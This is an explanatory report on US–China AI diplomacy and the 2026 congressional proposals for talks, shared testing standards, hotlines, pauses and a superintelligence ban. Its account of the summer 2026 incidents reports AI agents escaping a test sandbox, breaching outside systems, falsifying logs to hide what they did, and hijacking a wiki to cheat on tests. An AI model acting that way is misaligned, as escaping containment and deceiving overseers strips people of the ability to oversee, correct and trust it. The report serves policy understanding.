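# Proposals for US–China talks and international limits on AI development, and what stands in their way

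## How limits on AI became a matter between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese companies build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In 2026 members of the US Congress pressed President Donald Trump to negotiate with China, or with a larger group of countries, over how far and how fast those companies may develop the technology. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. Neither promised to slow development, and Trump has rejected international rules that would require a slowdown.

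### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training a frontier model typically takes more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Calculation on that scale needs many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Governments can count chips and buildings much more easily than ideas or lines of code, so many proposals for limiting AI set the limit in compute.

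Few countries have the computing power to build such models. A United Nations scientific panel cited estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It does not exist yet, and people who work on AI disagree about how near it is. A similar term now has a much broader official meaning in the US. Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order, whose full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new terms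 the same scope that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law. That legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, as lawyers explain in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. It therefore includes spam filters as well as frontier models.

The order changes no statute, and only Congress can alter the legal definition, though the president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new one, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned that the two terms are easy to confuse. The US government's "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing is about AI in general, whereas a senator who wants to ban superintelligence is using the word in the scientists'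 narrower sense. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, wrote of a hotline in case "a super intelligence system goes dangerously wrong". The officials probably have in mind an uncontrolled software agent in somebody's network, but a reader who knows only the scientists' sense of the word would picture something far stranger.

### Five rungs

Proposals for US–China agreement on AI differ mainly in how much each government would have to give up, and they fall into five levels on that scale.

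| Rung | What the governments agree to do | What changes for AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talks | Meet and explain how each sees the risks | Nothing |
| Incident channel | Warn each other of a serious AI accident or attack | They have to report such incidents to their own government |
| Common testing standards | Have models tested, audited or reported on in the same way | More work around a release, though development need not slow |
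| Limits | Restrict what companies may build or how fast, by a pause, a ban or a cap on training compute | They build some models later, or never |
| Limits with verification | Accept a limit together with a means for each side to check the other | As under limits, plus outside monitoring of chips, data centres or training |

The ladder is only a way to sort proposals. Governments could agree on a ban without first setting up an incident channel, and they could attach inspections to a testing standard. Any rung above talks can be a treaty or a *political commitment*, a promise between governments that is not legally binding.

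The largest step is from standards to limits. A government that tests its companies' models carefully still has the models, so it loses fairly little if the other side tests carelessly. Under a pause or a cap, a side that keeps its word may fall behind one that cheats. If neither side can check a limit, each has to trust the other a great deal, which is why verification is a separate step.

Strictly speaking, "dialogue" is the lowest level of cooperation. In political speech it comes to suggest more, because people who want limits call for dialogue as the way to get them, and governments that do not want limits can hold a dialogue and cite it as evidence of action. The experts VOA interviewed about the September agreement distinguished between levels of cooperation. They thought Washington and Beijing might manage to set up a system for notifying each other of incidents, but did not expect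 talks on comprehensive rules for AI.

### Before 2026

Governments first discussed frontier AI together in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Britain, the host, invited both the United States and China. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to cooperate on understanding the risks but did not commit to any limits or a common test.

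Later that month President Joe Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their officials should talk about AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions, which by then included *export controls*, rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The two sides issued no joint statement and had not held a second round by the end of 2025.

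Biden and Xi got somewhat further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the most concrete point about AI that the two countries' leaders had agreed on. But it covers only one use of AI and does not limit what either country can build. It was also a political commitment with no means of verification. A few months later, under Trump, the United States declined to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris.

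Meanwhile, the United Nations was setting up two bodies for all its members. The first is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which member states committed to in the 2024 Global Digital Compact and the General Assembly created by resolution A/RES/79/325 (United Nations, 2026). The second is a panel of 40 scientists and other experts, whose job is to give governments evidence.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also described a dilemma that recurs throughout the debate on limits. Policymakers need evidence before they act, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may act too late to help. Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said that science cannot currently guarantee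 that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, dpa-AFX reported. The experts had three months to do the work, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), so their report is better read as a survey of what researchers already knew than as new evidence.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In the written submissions beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping poorer countries with the skills and infrastructure that AI requires) first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The meeting's two chairs, the ambassadors of El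 Salvador and Estonia, later listed four areas where they saw views converging. The first two were AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks, and the persistent gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments did not negotiate or sign the chairs' summary, so the Dialogue counts as talks on the ladder. It next meets in New York in May 2027.

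In UN News' *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*, one of the chairs, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, identified a deeper difficulty: the frontier developers are basically in two countries. Other states have some leverage over them, since Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. But a limit on frontier models would restrain American and Chinese companies first, and it is hard to see how the other delegations could secure one if Washington and Beijing did not want it. Washington, at least, does not want the UN to impose one. According to Mondaq, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued before the Security Council in September 2026 that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation.

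### The summer of 2026

Congress took up the question with some urgency only after a series of incidents involving AI agents, which are models that use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was evaluating agents in a test environment meant to contain them. The agents broke out, connected to the internet and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Nearly 700 agents took part, and they falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA.

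Other cases came to light around the same time. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and used it as a base for cheating in tests, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. At the end of July, Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

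The best-known of these incidents was domestic, since Hugging Face is an American company. In the German and Australian incidents, software from a company in San Francisco ended up in systems abroad, and there is no sign that anyone at the company had picked the target. The same could happen in China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the hospital were in Shanghai and the AI agent were American, officials in Beijing could not easily tell the accident from a deliberate attack. Officials in Washington might not know either, unless the company had already told them.

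That is a good argument for an incident channel but a weaker one for limits, because all the agents in these cases ran on American models, and Congress could order American companies to contain their agents better without China's agreement. Limits became an international issue mostly because of an objection to regulating AI at home. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN on 13 September that if Congress rushed into regulating AI, "we will lose the race to China", as The Straits Times reported. Anyone who accepts this objection and still wants limits has to ask whether China would accept them too.

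On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a series of posts, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

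There is some support for Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Sincere belief among a laboratory's staff does not establish how large the danger is, and both men said that current models pose no risk of extinction, as reported in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

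Coxon offered less evidence about Anthropic's conduct. He had been there for only four months, and he told the news site Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried about what it would do under growing pressure to race. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts asking whether he had coordinated with non-profit groups that campaign on AI risk. Coxon said the decision was his own, and he had left before any of his shares in the company vested.

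His account matters for relations with China because it offers an explanation of why people who fear a technology keep building it. He wrote that Anthropic's staff believe that no one else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology first. He told Axios that excessive fear of OpenAI and of China served to justify moving faster. He also floated a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which counts as a limit on the ladder, and doubted that the industry was on course to stop a global race by itself.

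On 9 September, the day after the resignation, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for an urgent dialogue with China to set up safety guardrails and testing regimes, ahead of talks the two governments had planned for later that month. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, covers his call and a much more drastic demand from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and other progressives for a ban on superintelligence.

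## What members of Congress have asked for

Senator Van Hollen issued his call of 9 September alone, as a public statement. By 23 September, members of both houses had drafted three letters to the administration and two bills that deal with AI beyond America's borders. These members all want the United States to seek an agreement with China or with many governments at once. They disagree about what an agreement should contain and whether American companies should have to stop before anyone else has promised to.

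A letter from members of Congress has no legal force and takes little effort to sign, so it is better evidence of what they want the president to hear than of how they would vote. A bill is usually more informative, even if it never becomes law, because whoever drafts it has to decide which department must do what, and with what money.

### Three letters to the administration

The earliest and broadest letter was an appeal to Trump by Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, which urged his administration to "lead a coordinated international effort to establish a global framework" for AI. Gold (2026), in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, reported on 14 September that House Democrats were circulating it.

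"Framework" is a broad term that could cover a common set of tests or a ceiling on training compute that halts the largest projects. Ansari was more definite about the process, which would involve many governments and be led by the United States. The obstacles are that the frontier developers are in two countries and the administration opposes new international structures. But if only the United States and China accepted a limit, a developer could in principle move its work to a third country with enough chips and electricity. A wider agreement would close off some of those options.

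Ansari also signed the next letter, so she presumably does not see the global route and the Chinese one as rivals. On 18 September 29 House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, led the letter with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, the senior Democrats on two of its subcommittees. They asked the two secretaries to open a sustained dialogue with China on AI safety at the governments' meeting the following week, and they gave it four aims:

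- agree on shared standards and red lines
- set up a standing crisis channel, for emergencies and for reports of "anomalous events"
- deal with the spread of advanced AI capability to third parties
- help American and Chinese researchers talk to each other about risks

Researcher talks and a crisis channel are among the least ambitious proposals. The channel would carry more than a hotline does, because an "anomalous event" need not be an emergency. For example, a laboratory might catch its AI agents probing a foreign network and stop them in time. Reports of such near misses could teach the other side a lot, but they would also embarrass the company and might reveal what its models can do. Both governments would therefore have reasons to interpret "anomalous event" narrowly.

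It is harder to say whether red lines count as limits on AI development. People in AI governance use the term for things that no AI system should be allowed to do, or be able to do. A rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons restricts how people use a model, but not what companies build. A rule against models that can copy themselves onto other computers does restrict what companies may build, so it counts as a limit. The signatories did not specify in their list of aims which kind they meant.

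The aim about third parties has no level of its own. The two governments would work together to keep a capability away from others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they backed the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Terrorist groups are the easy case, but open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are difficult. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models that way, so the Chinese government would have to change how those companies do business.

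The four aims do not include a pause or verification. The signatories called the purpose of the dialogue "focused and practical". The best-supported part of their case is the risk of miscalculation, since the two countries that build the most capable models had no reliable way to warn each other of danger. The record of official contacts before 2026 supports this, as there was one meeting in Geneva and no second round.

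Van Hollen's own letter went further. He sent it to Trump on 23 September, the day before the president was due to meet Xi, and 16 other Democratic senators signed it, including Maria Cantwell of Washington, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they called on Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on the development, testing and use of frontier models. In the passages that the committee's Democrats quoted, the senators made the milder request that both governments "discuss" guardrails and global standards. They said the talks should cover standards for development and testing, the monitoring of models, human control over autonomous systems, and technical ways to verify whatever the two sides agree.

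The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in the development of advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). This is the most ambitious request in any of the letters, but IANS's account doesn't specify how long the pause would last, which models it would cover or what would end it. Those details would decide what each side gave up. For example, a six-month halt to the largest training runs would hurt whichever country was about to start one, while a halt to releases would still let laboratories develop models privately.

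The senators said they wanted a pause to keep AI out of cyberattacks, biological weapons development and other harmful activities. A pause on development would not remove existing models that people could misuse in these ways. It could keep more dangerous models from appearing while governments worked out safeguards, but this benefit is smaller than the letter's reasoning suggests.

The senators cited the nuclear talks between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent. The two countries were hostile but still reached agreements that included ways to check compliance, so rivals can make such deals. It is less clear whether anyone can check a limit on AI, because a training run is much harder to recognise than a missile silo.

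The senators' letter calls for people to keep meaningful control over AI in military systems generally, including autonomous and unmanned ones. This goes beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

The senators found current safeguards insufficient in both countries. American developers can submit their models for testing before release but do not have to. China reportedly requires testing and registration for some AI applications, though the senators were unsure how consistently officials apply the rules. They asked Congress and the companies to keep working on stronger American safeguards without waiting for an agreement with Beijing.

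### The Liccardo–Kiley bill

The senators wanted Trump to raise AI with Xi in person rather than leave it to lower-level officials. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose California district covers much of Silicon Valley, argued instead that experts must do a lot of technical work before political leaders can usefully negotiate, according to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*.

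Liccardo's co-sponsor is Kevin Kiley, also of California. Liccardo called the bill bipartisan in a 22 September release carried by Targeted News Service. Kiley won his seat as a Republican but now sits as an independent, so strictly speaking the bill had no Republican sponsor when it was introduced.

Liccardo announced that the two would introduce the bill that day. IANS described its contents on 23 September but gave no bill number and quoted none of the legal text. Bills are often narrower or vaguer than their sponsors' descriptions, which matters most for the part about legal barriers.

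The bill would remove legal barriers that prevent American AI safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese counterparts. IANS did not name the laws, and several could restrict such discussions.

Export controls are the most likely legal obstacle. Under the Export Administration Regulations, an American who explains controlled technology to a Chinese engineer has exported it, even if they only talk, and may need a licence. Published research is exempt, so two academics can discuss it freely. But the rules can still cover unpublished details, such as how a laboratory's safeguards work or how its testers get a model to reveal a dangerous ability. The Chinese participants' employer may also be on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. In early 2025 the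 department added Zhipu, a leading Chinese model developer, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped to host a meeting of Chinese and Western safety researchers in 2024.

Since 2011, a clause in Congress's annual spending laws known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China, unless a later law specifically authorises it or the agency certifies in advance that the exchange will not pass on sensitive technology. The Liccardo–Kiley bill could provide that authorisation.

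Antitrust law might worry the companies, since rivals that discuss when to release their products can look like a cartel. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids private citizens to negotiate with a foreign government over its disputes with the United States, but it is mostly a theoretical concern because no court has ever convicted anyone under it.

It is hard to know how much this matters in practice. American and Chinese researchers have met at conferences and in private dialogues for years without a special law. The people with the most to tell each other are those who work on unreleased models, and the rules probably do keep them quiet, because their employers' lawyers have good reason to be careful.

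The State Department and other parts of the administration would have to negotiate binding and verifiable safeguards with China. According to IANS, these would cover model testing, independent audits, transparency, incident reporting and verification of compliance. They are standards rather than limits, since a company could meet all of them and still train the largest model it could afford.

The bill combines a standard with verification, which seems a sensible aim. Cheating on a testing standard does the other side fairly little harm, so the checks need not be perfect. But a model can pass every agreed test and still be dangerous in a way the tests do not cover. Liccardo talks of "red lines", which might add an outright prohibition, but the subjects for negotiation do not include one.

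The **hotline** would be a direct line between the two governments for urgent communication about serious AI risks or incidents. Liccardo treats it as the fallback, saying that with red lines now, "we can avoid the need for red phones later".

Negotiators would focus on the loss of human control over AI systems and on systems that fail to stay aligned with their intended purposes. They would also discuss major cybersecurity dangers and the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse. Military AI is not listed as a separate subject, although the senators raised it. Omitting it probably makes agreement easier, because neither military has to explain how it uses drones, but it also leaves out the setting in which an AI accident could most easily start a war.

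**Money for testing.** The bill would authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. CAISI would bring together experts from industry, universities and civil society to develop common standards for testing, evaluation and verification. Authorising the money only permits the spending, and Congress would have to provide the funds in a separate appropriations law.

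Until experts settle on common testing standards, an agreement that every model must pass a safety test would commit two governments to little. Suppose they agree that no company may release a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen. Testers in each country would still have to decide who counts as an amateur, which tools the model may use, and how hard to try to get past its refusals. The same model could pass or fail depending on those choices.

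Participating experts would not be allowed to disclose proprietary intellectual property, sensitive cybersecurity or national security information, or anything that could support distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy some of its abilities. The Commerce Department would separately have to pursue protections against the loss of American intellectual property through distillation.

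These prohibitions address the objection that talks about safety would leak technology to a rival, but they also limit what the talks can achieve. For example, a good test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks contains details of real attacks, which are sensitive cybersecurity information. The experts could probably compare general methods quite freely, but they would find it much harder to examine a particular model together or to explain why one of them thinks a test is too easy.

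The State and Commerce departments would have to update Congress on the negotiations every month, which is frequent for diplomacy. Members would learn quickly if the administration let the talks lapse, as happened after the 2024 meeting in Geneva, but the updates would not force a president to make progress.

The evidence is mixed on whether leaders or experts should go first. The officials' meeting in Geneva in 2024 produced no results, while Biden and Xi agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons six months later. Unlike that statement of principle, though, a testing standard requires shared measurements. Arms control offers a precedent for starting with experts, as Liccardo proposes. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to study how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, and the governments opened negotiations that autumn. They took five years to conclude a treaty,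 and it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. The expert talks helped, but the two sides still disagreed over what each could check.

### A ban on superintelligence

Unlike the proposals so far, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict American companies before governments reached an agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, the day of Van Hollen's letter.

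In the release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors define a superintelligent AI as one that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". That is a lower bar than researchers usually set, since the AI would not have to outdo the best humans by a wide margin. The sponsors do not specify in the release which humans are the benchmark. If a regulator picked the average adult, the ban could cover systems well short of what researchers call superintelligence.

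A system would also count if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This second test depends only on how dangerous the system is, so it could cover a model that is highly capable in biology but mediocre in other fields.

Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The regulator would therefore control when the pause ended, whereas the senators' letter set no condition for ending its pause. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

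The regulator, a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, would monitor frontier systems from development onwards. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. A company that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

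Casar added that the bill would immediately halt certain other capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of human researchers. This provision would probably be the first to affect companies, because the sponsors say models can already automate that kind of research.

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence. The summary mentions no deadline, lead negotiator or reports to Congress. These instructions to diplomats are looser than those in the Liccardo–Kiley bill, which names the departments that must negotiate and the subjects they must cover.

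The ban would require American companies to stop even if Beijing refused every agreement, and critics who fear losing to China will object to that. The sponsors' protection against losing is the reference to export controls, which could slow foreign developers even without their governments' agreement.

Sanders had already tried to use chips as leverage in S. 4214, a bill he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. The bill's text would impose a moratorium on new data centres until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI. It would also bar exports of computing hardware, including AI chips, to any country without such protections, including China, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. A foreign government could in principle regain access by passing its own protections,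 a crude form of reciprocity that requires no negotiation.

The Los Angeles Times reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed the September bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Like Coxon's resignation, these statements show that some insiders are seriously worried, but not how many of their colleagues agree or whether a ban would work.

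### The proposals side by side

Cantwell proposed a six-point framework on 7 October, two weeks after she signed Van Hollen's letter. The framework, which is not a bill, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write safety requirements for advanced models, and independent auditors check the models before release. According to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*, she wanted a secure crisis channel with Beijing modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. She asked less of China than the letter had, because she proposed common standards and the exchange of information about serious incidents only with allies, with whom she would also coordinate export controls.

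| Proposal | Backers | Who would act | Other parties | Main requests | Highest rung |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ansari letter, September | House Democrats | The president | Many governments | A US-led global framework for AI | Standards or limits, depending on the framework |
| Meeks letter, 18 September | 29 House Democrats | Secretaries of State and the Treasury | China | Shared standards and red lines, a crisis channel, action on the spread of AI to third parties, researcher talks | Standards, or limits if a red line forbids building something |
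| Liccardo–Kiley bill, 22 September | One Democrat, one independent | State and Commerce departments | China | Binding safeguards on testing, audits, transparency and incident reports; a hotline; expert talks | Standards, with verification added |
| Van Hollen letter, 23 September | 17 Democratic senators | The president | China first, then others | A formal agreement on testing, monitoring and human control, with verification; consideration of a mutual pause | Limits with verification, if Trump took up the pause |
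| Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September | One independent, one Democrat | A new department at home, US diplomats abroad | All countries | A ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause at home; agreements to extend the ban | Limits |
| Cantwell framework, 7 October | One Democratic senator | Congress and the administration | China for the hotline, allies for the rest | A crisis channel; common standards and export controls with allies | Incident channel with China, standards with allies |

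Nobody in the table has worked out both a limit on the two countries and a way to check it. The senators named both but only asked Trump to consider the pause. Sanders and Casar propose a detailed limit for American companies but say little about how other countries would come to accept it. Liccardo and Kiley have thought hardest about what negotiators would need, but they are not asking for a limit.

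The backers of these proposals overlap more than it appears from the table, so they don't divide neatly into separate groups favoring talks and limits. Casar wants to ban superintelligence outright, but he also signed the Meeks letter, a much more modest request. Presumably he thinks a crisis channel is worth having while the debate over a ban continues.

### Where Republicans stand

No Republican signed the Meeks letter or Van Hollen's, and Ansari's was circulating among Democrats. Republicans who wanted rules for AI backed domestic ones. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Semafor described a growing behind-the-scenes consensus on another Senate bill, which Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were working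 on with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. A bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

Speaker Johnson objected to hasty regulation at home by warning about losing the race to China. That objection seems weaker against an agreement that also binds China, yet Republicans were more willing to sponsor the domestic rules. The president's position may explain some of this. A Republican who backs an audit requirement is disagreeing with Trump about regulation, while one who backs a mutual pause is also telling him how to deal with Xi.

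There is a little more overlap outside Congress. Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, have joined in opposing data centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Opposition to data centres has local causes, such as electricity prices, so it is a poor guide to what Republican voters or politicians think about agreements with China.

One of the domestic bills closely resembles what Liccardo wants from Beijing. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July by the Republican Jay Obernolte of California and the Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would require developers of frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. The Liccardo–Kiley list for negotiation also includes transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. It would be awkward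 for American negotiators to ask China for audits that American law did not require. On 17 September Liccardo said of Obernolte's work, "We need to get Jay's legislation done," according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). At the time, no AI bill from Obernolte and Trahan's wider package had reached the House floor.

### Since the November election

The most substantial new proposal since the election is also domestic. On 19 November Jacobs, who co-led the letter to Rubio and Bessent, published the outline of a Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act with Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, and Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia. The act would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models. It would let the government impose civil penalties and, in an emergency,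 stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

Maloy stressed clear rules, outside checks on the companies' work and room for states to add their own safeguards. Neither she nor her colleagues mentioned China or an international agreement in the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Two of the three had signed the September letter on diplomacy with Beijing, so the omission probably reflects what a Republican partner would support, or that different bills cover different subjects. The outline was not yet a bill, and Beyer was still inviting experts to comment on the forthcoming text.

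Representative Ted Lieu of California, who also signed that letter, wanted Congress to act before the new members arrive in January. His AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which he wrote with Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, dates from July. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and brought an operator at least $500 million from sales to others in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day.

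Lieu and Moran gave other countries no role in these provisions, but a president who wanted to keep an agreement with Beijing would need a power like this over American companies. As drafted, the power applies only after an incident outside structured testing, and only to systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach might not have qualified, because it began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

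Companies would have 15 days to report an incident to the department. That may be soon enough for a regulator, but officials would need to hear from the company within hours if they had to convince Beijing that an attack on a Shanghai hospital was an accident.

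## Whether shared rules would answer the fear of losing to China

Domestic AI bills, whatever their contents, meet the objection that Congress can bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so a rule that slows development slows only one side. Speaker Johnson makes this objection, and The Straits Times reported that he called losing the race "a threat to every single American". Supporters of an agreement with Beijing reply that if China accepts the same rule, neither side loses ground, so the fear of losing is a reason to negotiate rather than to do nothing. This reply works only under some conditions.

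### The case against going alone

Johnson was talking about an emergency session of Congress, so part of his complaint was about haste, which no agreement with China would address. But his point about China is stronger than he could make it in a television interview.

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* If Chinese developers kept up their present speed, a rule that delayed American developers by seven months would erase that lead. The lead might also matter a great deal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could replace a world of independent powers with a hierarchy. A government could worry about being subordinate in that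 hierarchy even if it thought the outcome unlikely.

A sceptic can accept that advanced AI might kill everyone and still object to the United States stopping alone. If China carries on, the dangerous systems still arrive, perhaps a little later, and Americans have less say over how their makers handle them. On this view, a country that stops alone gives up its lead and gains hardly any safety.

Critics used the argument against an earlier proposal too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, answered that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

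### The reply, and who makes it

The argument that shared rules would answer this fear rests on four premises. First, America's national security depends on its position relative to China. Second, a rule that delays both countries equally does not change that position. If developers in both countries must test for 60 more days before a release, a seven-month gap remains seven months. Third, China has its own reasons to accept such a rule, because an AI system that escaped human control would threaten Chinese people too. Fourth, each government can find out whether the other is complying.

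Johnson could accept the first premise, and the second is arithmetic, at least for a fixed delay. The argument depends mostly on the other two, which are claims about the Chinese government and about technology.

In Congress, the senators who signed Van Hollen's letter and the sponsors of the Liccardo–Kiley bill rely on this reasoning, since they want safeguards that China would also have to accept and that both sides could verify. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies made a similar argument in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development,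 in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors.

The signatories wanted governments to have the option of a stop or a pause later. They did not ask for either, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. So the statement is good evidence that many insiders would like governments to have that option, and weaker evidence that they would agree on when to use it.

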